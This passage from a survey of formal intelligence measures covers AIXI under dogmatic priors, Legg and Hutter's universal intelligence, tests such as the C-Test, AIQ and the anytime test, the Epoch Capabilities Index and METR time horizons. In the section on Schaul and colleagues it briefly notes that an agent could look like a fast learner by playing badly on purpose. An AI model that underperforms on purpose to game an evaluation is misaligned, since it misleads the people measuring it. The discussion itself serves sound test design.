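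Suppose the agent expects an average future reward of 0.3 if it keeps pressing left, and would expect 0.9 from pressing right under the ordinary prior. The two parts of its prior agree about what happens when it presses left, so that estimate stays at 0.3. Its estimate for pressing right is now 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so it presses left.

Experience does not correct the mistake, because both parts of the prior give the same probability to whatever the agent sees while it presses left. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the weights at 99% and 1%. The agent will consider leaving the policy only when the policy's expected reward has fallen to about 0.01, because then it has little to lose. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that gives some reward. In a prediction task, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing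 at random.

Three results about scores follow.

| Held fixed | Free to vary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's weights | AIXI's prior | AIXI can score close to the minimum |
| AIXI and its prior | The evaluator's weights | AIXI can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1 |
| Any computable policy | The evaluator's weights | The policy can score close to the maximum |

The argument for the first result starts with the lowest-scoring agent, which minimises expected reward and which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". No computable policy matches this agent exactly, but a table could store its choices for, say, the first thousand steps, and discounting can make later steps add almost nothing to the score. A sufficiently strong dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow this table, so AIXI scores almost as badly as the agent that minimises expected reward.

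The second result depends only on AIXI's first action. The evaluator gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Hibbard had described a similar environment in 2008, built from a table of AIXI's possible behaviour over its first n steps.

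For the third, the evaluator adopts weights that are dogmatic about the chosen policy. An AIXI that shares those weights gets the highest score under them, and it does almost exactly what the policy does, so the policy's own score must be nearly as high. Leike and Hutter remark that even "do nothing" can come arbitrarily close to being the most intelligent policy.

They also construct an "indifference prior", which gives all policies the same score when the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, m. With two buttons, left and right, the machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and swaps the buttons at each step where the key has a 1. Because all keys have equal weight, the environment is equally likely to receive left or right whatever the agent presses, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

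### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality does not depend on weights, but it does not rule out foolish policies. Leike and Hutter prove this using "buddy environments" that favor a given policy. If another policy beats a foolish one somewhere, there must be some history after which the two choose different actions, say left for the foolish policy and right for the other. A buddy environment replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after left and 0 forever after right. The foolish policy does better there, so the other policy does not beat or equal it everywhere. The same argument applies to any other policy that beats the foolish one somewhere, so the foolish policy is Pareto optimal.

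The buddy environment is computable even if the foolish policy is not, because a program for it needs to contain only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments too.

### Why a bad prior does less harm to prediction

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can hurt an agent that only predicts. Such an agent might have a weighted list of candidate bit sequences and always predict the next bit that has more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction rules out candidates with at least half of the remaining weight. If the true sequence starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the agent can make at most ten mistakes, since an eleventh would leave less total weight than the true sequence has. On a machine where the sequence is 7 bits more complex, the limit rises to 17 mistakes, even over an infinite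 sequence.

This argument relies on the predictor seeing the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an acting agent sees only the consequences of what it did. Leike stresses that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly with any prior. But it may not learn what other actions would have earned, and the dogmatic prior is wrong only about those other actions.

A poor choice of weights does less harm if the prior leaves out environments with traps, because a Bayesian agent can then often learn to act optimally from any positive starting weights. AIXI has no such guarantee, even in a harmless bandit problem, because its prior includes hells.

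A poor choice of weights is even harder to correct than a poor prior, because an agent can revise its prior as it gets data, while the evaluator keeps the same weights no matter how much the agent does.

### Equal weights and no free lunch

If the choice of machine is arbitrary, one could instead give equal weight to each environment on a finite list. Hibbard proved a version of the No Free Lunch theorem for this case. His environments are finite-state machines in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He considers only machines that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

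A game with two rounds shows why. In each round, the agent presses left or right, and each button gives a reward of 0 or 1. The game has four rewards to set, so there are 16 versions of it. Left gives 1 in round one in eight of them. Among those eight, left gives 1 in round two in four, and so does right. An agent rewarded for pressing left therefore can't infer which button to press next, and an agent that repeats successful actions averages a total reward of 1 across the 16 versions, like every other agent.

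Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states by arguing that the physical universe satisfies it because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still learn from experience because new situations resemble old ones. Equal weights remove this advantage, because for every environment where the resemblance is a good guide, there is another where it misleads. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments whose past helps to predict their future. This is a reason to use unequal weights, but it doesn't show that the weights should be 2^(−K).

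He doubts that shorter programs should get more weight. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer the shorter of two programs that explain the same data. But a measure of intelligence uses programs as questions, and longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. The weights must eventually shrink if there are infinitely many environments, but if program size is capped, they can keep rising with length up to the cap. The argument for favouring longer programs is weaker than it looks, because a complex environment can also be very easy, for example if it always gives the maximum reward.

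### The dispute over Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by arguing that a rational agent considers simpler hypotheses more probable. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but reject this argument. As economists, they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true one. They say "simplicity" is also vague, and people differ enormously in how they interpret it. Science finds both simple and complex things, such as elementary particles and galaxies, or binary chips and the internet.

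They also distinguish this belief from a different argument for simplicity in machine learning, which the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg set out in 2025. That argument concerns how well a method's results carry over to new data, and it does not assume that the truth is simple. One hypothesis chosen in advance has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 coin tosses by luck, but with a million hypotheses, the chance that at least one matches is about 62 per cent. There are few short programs, so a good fit from one of them is less likely to be luck, which is a reason to search a short list first.

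Some of these criticisms apply less strongly to Legg and Hutter than others. Kolmogorov complexity gives "simplicity" an exact meaning once someone has chosen a machine, though people can still disagree about which machine to choose. Galaxies are not good evidence against the razor, because a short program containing a few physical laws might generate them. Dominitz and Manski also criticise using simplicity to pick one hypothesis out of many, but Legg and Hutter give every hypothesis some weight.

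The objection about foundations is harder to answer because Legg and Hutter chose weights that reward the use of Occam's razor, so an agent's high score is not evidence that the razor is correct. The need for a finite total doesn't justify favoring simple environments, since it only forces weights to shrink in the long run. An evaluator could give the heaviest weights to environments of around 1,000 bits and smaller weights to more complex ones.

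### The search for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived, so one response is to restrict which machines are allowed. Hibbard mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using the universal machine with the fewest states, which would exclude a machine with a million random bits built in. But a Turing machine can use fewer states if it has more symbols, and Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that two states are enough for a universal one. The rule would therefore also have to specify how to count symbols. Even then, there is no reason to think that the machine it selects would weight environments sensibly.

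Hibbard's remedy is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for actions and observations. Short programs in it tend to respond smoothly to what the agent does, much as the physical world does. He also sets a minimum and a maximum program length, so that a few tiny environments can't dominate the score. This is a sensible way to design a test, but in doing so he openly tailors the weights to our world and gives up the aim of covering all computable environments.

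Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. Judging by their figures, the restriction may also fail to exclude dogmatic priors. If the threshold for abandoning the policy is 0.01, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with a 7-bit translator. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, but this need not take many bits if the policy is as simple as "always press left".

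Leike gives an example in which the translator has length zero. Hutter's AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI, uses a program only after finding a proof that the program never overestimates its own expected reward. Leike's machine gives the same results as an ordinary one, but at each step it also continues a search for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would report an impossibly high value if it found one. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, this never happens. But a proof that some program never overestimates would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore never finds a program it is allowed to use.

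Müller tried to find natural machines by using the fact that unnatural ones are hard to imitate. The natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the machine with the built-in string, which needs only one extra bit to imitate the natural machine. Müller considered a random walk among universal machines, in which feeding a machine one bit can turn it into a different machine, as the bit 1 turns the machine with the built-in string into the natural one. If the walk settled into a pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was. Averaging over machines with these shares as weights would give a complexity that didn't depend on any single machine.

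The walk does not settle into a stationary distribution. Müller showed this by constructing an endless chain of universal machines in which the probability of moving from one machine to the next quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never leave. He compares this to a computer virus, since each machine imitates many slightly altered copies of itself. The walk does settle when it is restricted to certain sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set.

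Müller also concludes, for a more general reason, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. For any machine, there is another that gives the same outputs under different names, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. For example, a string of bits describing a box of gas could list the particles' positions and then their velocities, or the other way round. Switching between these formats only renames the possible states, but it can change which of them have short programs.

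An evaluator can still reject a machine as unreasonable if someone has obviously built it around a particular environment, and can check whether a ranking holds on several ordinary machines. But "the most intelligent agent" is an incomplete description until someone names the machine. Leike and Hutter accept this and call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence. Leike adds that the results seriously challenge Hutter's earlier expectation that AIXI would be "universally optimal".

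### Comparing agents without weights

Dominitz and Manski describe two criteria from decision theory that compare options without assigning probabilities. The maximin criterion, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, ranks each agent by its lowest value in any environment on the evaluator's list. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested minimax regret, which favors the agent whose largest regret is smallest. In the Two Coins Game, that agent was the learner.

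In two example environments, the best attainable values are 0.9 and 0.6. Agent A achieves 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B achieves 0.5 in both.

| Criterion | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 | A |
| Worst case | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Maximum regret | 0.5 | 0.4 | B |

A loses nothing in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, while B loses 0.4 and 0.1. A has the higher weighted sum whenever the first environment has more than half the weight. Maximum regret and worst-case value can also rank the agents differently. If A's second value were 0.3, its maximum regret would fall to 0.3, below B's 0.4, but B would still have the better worst case.

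Neither criterion needs weights, but both are very sensitive to which environments are included. If the evaluator adds a third environment where A earns 0.2 and B earns 0.05, B's worst case falls to 0.05 while A's stays at 0.1, so A moves ahead. In a weighted sum, an environment with a tiny weight could hardly have reversed the ranking.

The criteria stop being useful when the list contains all computable environments. One of these environments gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does, so every agent has the same worst case. For any agent whose first action is fixed, there is an environment where that action leads to hell and another action would have led to heaven, so all such agents have the largest possible maximum regret. Before applying either criterion, Dominitz and Manski would discard any option if another did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but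 by Leike and Hutter's theorem this removes no policies.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* replaces the sum with an election in which each environment counts as one vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the size of the difference. In the table, A and B would get one vote each. Ignoring size makes some sense because multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 changes nothing else about it, and neither scale is the correct one. The proposal covers only deterministic agents and environments.

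With finitely many voters, elections of this kind are subject to Arrow's impossibility theorem. If there are at least three candidates, the result must respect unanimous preferences, and the ranking of two candidates may depend only on how voters rank those two, then the only method that always works is to let one voter decide everything. Here the voters are environments, and the candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". A single environment would therefore decide every comparison, which defeats the purpose of using many environments.

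With infinitely many voters, another solution is to use an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which sets of environments are large enough to win. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, the overlap of two winning sets wins, the empty set loses, and for every set, either it or the set of all other environments wins. These conditions prevent circular rankings. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C on their overlap, which also wins.

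With a "free" ultrafilter, no single environment can determine how two agents compare, so no finite set of environments can either. Removing every environment of complexity up to 100, or up to a billion, would leave every ranking unchanged. In universal intelligence, by contrast, a finite set of environments determines nearly all of the score.

The drawback is that nobody can carry out the comparison in general, because mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot exhibit one. If A wins in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, some free ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher, so the ranking now depends on the choice of ultrafilter instead of the choice of machine. The method also gives no credit for combining strengths. Suppose a team acts like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. Either the environments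 that start with an even number form a winning set or the others do, so the team always ties with one of its members, even if it earns more than each of them in infinitely many environments.

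## Practical tests built on these definitions

Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence, so test designers must replace the incomputable parts of the definition. They have to choose a machine, a finite sample of environments and a time limit, and each choice makes the test less general than the definition.

### The C-Test

In 1998, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published the C-Test, in which a person or program has to continue a sequence of letters. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give these examples:

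| Complexity | Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |

The simpler sequence takes every third letter. The more complex one alternates between two patterns. One runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other takes every second letter (a, c, e), so g comes next.

The test grades each sequence by a quantity called Kt, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. It adds a charge for running time to the length of the program:

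Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p in bits + log₂(steps p takes)], over all programs p that print x

Suppose a 20-bit program prints a sequence in 1,024 steps, for a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that prints it in 8 steps has a lower total, 25 + 3 = 28, despite being longer. Counting time also makes the search finite. Once someone finds a program with a total of 28, they can abandon any program still running after 2²⁸ steps, because its total must already be higher. The search can still take a lot of computation. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-Test meant running over 2 trillion programs.

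A sequence can have more than one plausible continuation. The earlier formula, for example, continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58. The designers therefore kept only sequences whose simplest pattern was much simpler than any other pattern that fitted. This also reduced, but did not remove, the answers' dependence on the reference machine.

People's scores on the C-Test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. In 2007, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* called the C-Test the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far led to a usable test. But other researchers found that fairly simple programs written for the purpose could do reasonably well on typical IQ questions, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that this counts against the C-Test as a universal measure. Its sequences also do not respond to what the test-taker does. Legg and Hutter objected that success in the world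 takes more than being an "insightful spectator", since an agent must choose actions that affect what happens next.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that uses interactive environments and gives an approximate score whenever the examiner stops it. They wanted it to work for any agent, whatever its speed or intelligence.

A test that simply drew environments by their universal weights would keep repeating the same few, because by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rough estimate the 16 or so simplest have about 95 per cent of the weight. Many of these would also be useless for telling agents apart, such as one that always gives the same reward. Their test therefore admits only environments in which the agent can always still affect its reward within a set number of actions. The agent may become permanently stuck in one part of an environment, but its actions there must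 still affect its reward. This rule excludes the heavens and hells that cause so much trouble in the theory. It also excludes ordinary draughts, where a player can reach a position in which every move loses. The examiner could readmit draughts by changing the scoring so that losing in 45 moves was better than losing in 25.

The test measures complexity with a version of Kt that adds the program's length to the logarithm of its longest response time in any cycle. This keeps out environments that would leave the agent waiting for hours.

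Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let each reward range from −1 to 1 and require random behaviour to earn zero on average in every environment, so any score reliably above zero indicates behaviour better than chance. If rewards were never negative, the total would rise with the length of the test, whatever the agent did. A random agent with a one-in-three chance of earning 1 in each cycle would have about 3 after ten cycles and 333 after a thousand, although it had learned nothing. Averaging the rewards does not help if the total can never exceed 1, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, because the average over a thousand cycles is then at most 0.001.

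One example environment has three cells, each with a button. A white ball lies in one cell and a black ball in another. Pressing the button in the white ball's cell earns 1, pressing the one in the black ball's cell earns −1, and pressing the one in the empty cell earns 0. The environment uses only four of the six possible arrangements, each equally often. The white ball is in cell 1 in two of these four, and the black ball is never in that cell.

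| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always press button 1 | 0.50 |
| Always press button 2 | −0.25 |
| Always press button 3 | −0.25 |
| Press at random | 0 |
| Press the white ball's button | 1.00 |

An examiner could give an ape negative rewards without punishing it, by offering nothing for a low reward, one piece of fruit for a middling one and two for a high one.

After each environment, the test adjusts the difficulty and the time allowed:

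new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new time slot = old time slot × 1.5

If an agent averages a reward of 0.6 at complexity 10, the next environment has complexity 13. If it then averages −0.4, the complexity falls to 10.4. Making the change proportional to the reward prevents a form of cheating. With fixed steps, an agent could do very well in an easy environment, narrowly fail the next one to return to the easy level, and repeat this forever. The test also never uses the same environment twice, so memorising answers doesn't help.

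The time slots start at a microsecond because the examiner may not know how fast the agent is. The first 35 slots are all shorter than a second and together last only about three seconds. A ten-minute test has time for 48 environments. Suppose a person who needs a second to act earns nothing in the first 35 and 0.6 in each of the other 13. The person's score is 0.6 × 13/48 = 0.16. A program that is a thousand times faster but no better at the tasks misses only 18 slots and scores 0.38. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended speed to matter more when the test is short. An examiner who knows something about the agent can start with longer slots, but changing the starting point makes scores harder to compare.

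Another difficulty is that the final score averages the rewards without giving complex environments more weight. The test keeps raising complexity while rewards are positive, so a good agent soon meets environments it cannot master, and these lower its average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected good agents to stay above zero because complex environments also contain simple patterns, but they did not confirm this for their measure of complexity.

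A highly complex environment is not necessarily a hard one. For example, an environment might become complicated only after one particular series of ten actions. With two possible actions per cycle, a random agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing that series, so it will probably never encounter the complicated part.

### AIQ: random programs as environments

In 2011, Shane Legg and Joel Veness proposed a more direct test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs, ran each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. They did not need to calculate the complexity of each environment, because a given short program is more likely to be sampled than a given long one, which already gives simpler environments more weight. All programs that produce the same environment add to its weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the shortest.

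The programs are written in a language with eight instructions, such as "move along the tape" and "add one to this cell", to which Legg and Veness added one that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's recent actions and writes a reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90 per cent of programs stayed within the limit.

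Legg and Veness let the first bit of each program decide whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so that random behaviour would score zero on average. They then ran every program both ways, which reduced the effect of chance in which programs were sampled. They used trials of fixed length with no discounting rather than limiting the total reward, because nobody can check whether an arbitrary program stays within such a limit.

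Legg and Veness compared six kinds of agent. With trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the following order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random, for an AIQ of 0 |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-run value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also passes credit back to earlier actions |
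| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |

The middle three agents are versions of Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, and MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* used 10,000 sampled programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run. In shorter trials all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its detailed model seems to need a lot of experience before it raises its score, so the ranking depends on how long the evaluator lets the agents learn.

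The researchers then varied MC-AIXI itself in trials of 50,000 cycles. Simulating more futures per decision consistently raised its AIQ. Lengthening the history it used for prediction, which lets it learn a larger model, seemed to help only up to a depth of about 8, but the error bars were too wide to be sure. A longer history might still help in longer trials.

The main evidence for the test is that it ranks the agents in the order most researchers would have expected, though Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can show a test of intelligence to be correct. Contrived reference machines can produce absurd rankings, but the first and only language the researchers tried gave a sensible one. The order also survived changes to the number of symbols and the layout of the tape, but these were small. Legg and Veness expected that a language built around lists would favour agents that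 are good with lists, and that one built around logic would favour agents that are good with rules.

Trivial environments dominated the sample less than one might fear. Programs of 20 or more symbols had a substantial share of the probability. The researchers found programs of fewer than five symbols dull, and many of those with about 30 symbols incomprehensible.

### People against Q-learning

Hernández-Orallo's group built prototypes of their own test and gave them to both people and programs. In the thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) compared a small group of people with Q-learning on the same tasks. Insa Cabrera decided in advance that, for the test to succeed, the difference between their scores should match the expected difference in their real intelligence.

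The environments were small networks of up to nine cells. The player and two computer-controlled characters, called Good and Evil, moved from cell to cell. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. A reward lost half its value with every step until somebody entered the cell and took it. Good and Evil each repeated a fixed series of moves, about 100 long on average, so a player could do well by working out Good's route and following it closely. Because the two characters differed only in the sign of their rewards, a random player would average zero.

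People usually scored about the same as simple agents. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018) wrote in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* that the test could evaluate very different agents but failed to place them on the same scale. They considered this a fault in the test and suggested that it gave too little importance to human strengths in building on earlier knowledge and dealing with other intelligent agents. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

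All of them assumed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning and that a valid test must show it. But Legg and Hutter thought that some learning algorithms might come close to people on their measure. Someone who fully accepted universal intelligence as the definition could read the result as a finding about people rather than a flaw in the test. Researchers who reject that reading are relying on a different idea of intelligence that gives more weight to the environments people live in.

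Insa-Cabrera and colleagues later added other learning agents that competed or cooperated with the player. This makes the test circular, because the difficulty of a social environment depends on the other agents' intelligence, which is what the test is supposed to measure. One proposed solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, starts with very simple random agents and replaces those that earn little reward with agents drawn from the previous generation's survivors. Each generation should then create a harder environment than the last. Computing the distribution would take an enormous amount of processing, so the researchers used it as a guide for choosing opponents.

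### Pragmatic general intelligence

In 2010, Ben Goertzel proposed a definition that lets the evaluator choose the weights openly. An agent's pragmatic general intelligence is its average success over a stated distribution of environments and goals:

score = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g | μ) × V(π, μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g | μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V(π, μ, g) is how well policy π achieves the goal there. If all the weight is on one environment and one goal, the score is the expected utility achieved in that environment. If the environments get weights of 2^(−K) and each contains its own reward, the formula becomes Legg and Hutter's. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) relate Goertzel's idea to restricting the universal measure to a domain of interest, such as tasks at which people excel.

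Suppose a household wants to use a robot in the kitchen 70 per cent of the time and in the garden 30 per cent. In the kitchen, 80 per cent of the jobs are cooking and the rest are cleaning. All the garden jobs are weeding.

| Job | Weight | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cleaning | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weeding | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted score | | 0.65 | 0.69 |

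Robot B is better for this household, but A is better for a neighbour who divides the robot's time equally between kitchen and garden, scoring 0.69 to B's 0.61. The ranking still depends on the weights, as a universal measure's ranking depends on the choice of reference machine. Households can find the right weights by keeping a diary for a month, but there is no similar way to find the right universal Turing machine. Unlike a universal measure, though, the score covers only what the household listed.

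Schaul and colleagues chose games as their domain because people already make many varied games with clear scores. They criticised measures that weight success by the resources an agent consumes, and cited Goertzel for a simple variant, which divides reward by time. Under that variant, a careful agent that earns 0.9 in one second scores 0.9 per second, while a hasty one that earns 0.01 in a thousandth of a second scores 10 per second. Schaul and colleagues preferred to give every agent the same time budget.

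Under this proposal, the agent may practise for as much of the budget as it likes, and only the games it plays afterwards count. This avoids punishing an agent for exploring. If the test scored improvement instead, an agent could look like a fast learner by playing badly on purpose at the start. The final score shows what the agent can learn within the budget, but two agents that reach the same skill get the same score even if one needed far less practice.

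### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Evaluators of current AI models mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which lets evaluators compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

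*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s that reflects how quickly scores on it rise from low to high. In a standard model of this kind,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values for model capability and benchmark difficulty that best fit all the known results. The two have to be estimated together, because models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them.

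Three invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 show which tasks matter most when comparing a model at 169 with a model at 174.

| Difficulty | Model at 169 | Model at 174 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.3 |
| 170 | 47.5% | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| 220 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.4 |

The ECI's environments are the tasks that benchmark designers have built and Epoch AI has collected. A benchmark's influence depends on how well it separates the models, not on how simple or useful its tasks are. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from benchmarks whose difficulty is close to the models' level. A benchmark that every model fails has almost no effect on the ranking, however important its tasks are.

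Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculated difficulty from an environment's program, without using test-takers' results. Epoch AI's ECI estimates difficulty from the results of existing models, so the estimates can change when results from new models are added. Legg and Hutter rejected population-based scores for this reason. Epoch AI limits the problem by fixing two points on the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says the numbers are otherwise arbitrary and have no upper limit, so a score of 174 does not mean 16 per cent more capability than 150.

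The highest reported score is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Fable 5.2 is above that trend.

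In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed its statistical method to estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. For example, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance of surpassing Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, including how it handles perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. In the formula above, no finite capability produces a score of 100%, so analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower number. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% implies a capability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 69 points above. Results on other benchmarks would reduce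 the effect, but the choice of replacement can still matter.

A single number also hides differences between abilities. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, much as Deep Blue does on the universal measure. A high score also does not guarantee that a model will do a particular job well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that top the index.

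### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours, and its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(0.8d)), where d is the number of doublings from eight hours to the task's length. For a one-hour task, d is −3 and the model succeeds 92 per cent of the time. For a 64-hour task, d is 3 and it succeeds 8 per cent of the time. It succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours or less. Two models with the same horizon can have success curves of different steepness, so one cannot tell from the horizon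 alone how reliable a model is on short tasks.

Human time is easy to understand and, unlike the ECI's estimates of difficulty, does not depend on how other AI models perform. But it is a less natural scale for machines, since a computer can instantly multiply two 50-digit numbers that would take a person a long time to multiply by hand. The measure therefore mainly describes performance on the kinds of task in METR's set, and a model's horizon may be very different for other work.

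According to heeki's *Moving faster than policy*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling every four months, a rate that would mean eightfold growth in a year. "Reliably" may be a stricter standard than success half the time, but if the curve relating success to task length kept its shape, the lengths measured by either standard would grow at the same rate.

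A time horizon is a point on a curve rather than an average, so it doesn't weight tasks by importance, but an employer can supply the weights. Suppose 90 per cent of a firm's tasks take one hour and 10 per cent take 64 hours. The model with the eight-hour horizon would complete about 83 per cent of the tasks. If the firm measures utility in hours of human work completed, the long tasks make up most of the possible total, and the same model achieves only about 19 per cent of it.

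## How errors in a learned model reduce utility

An agent that plans with a learned model chooses the policy with the highest predicted value. But the utility it achieves depends on how that policy performs in the true environment, which can differ greatly from the prediction.

In the Two Coins Game, suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.8. The best guess is 2, which wins 64 cents a round on average. A player who doesn't know the probability of heads estimates it and makes the guess that would be best if the estimate were exact.

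| Estimate | Distance from 0.8 | Guess | Expects | Gets | Loss against best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 | $0.48 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| 0.66 | 0.14 | 1 | $0.45 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 2 | $0.49 | $0.64 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 2 | $0.98 | $0.64 | 0 |

Estimates of 0.60 and 0.66 both lose half of the available winnings, although 0.66 is closer to the truth. Any estimate above 2/3 leads to the right guess, so an estimate of 0.99 loses nothing, even though it is further from the truth than 0.66.

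The player with the estimate of 0.99 is still badly wrong about how much the game pays, which matters if another decision depends on it. Suppose the game costs 80 cents a round to enter. This player expects to win 98 cents a round, so they enter and lose 16 cents a round on average. The player with the estimate of 0.66 expects only 45 cents and rightly declines to play. Which model is more useful therefore depends on the decisions the agent has to make.

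### The simulation lemma

When actions have lasting effects, small errors in predicting the next state can add up. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, bounds their effect. It applies to Markov decision processes with rewards between 0 and 1. A policy's total discounted reward then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

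Two numbers describe how wrong the model is. The reward error, e_R, is the largest error in the expected reward for any state and action. The transition error, e_P, is the largest total absolute error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action. For example, if an action leads to state A with probability 0.70 and to B with 0.30, but the model has 0.71 and 0.29, the total error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This is twice the probability the model has misplaced, because the 0.01 it moved from B to A is counted once for each state.

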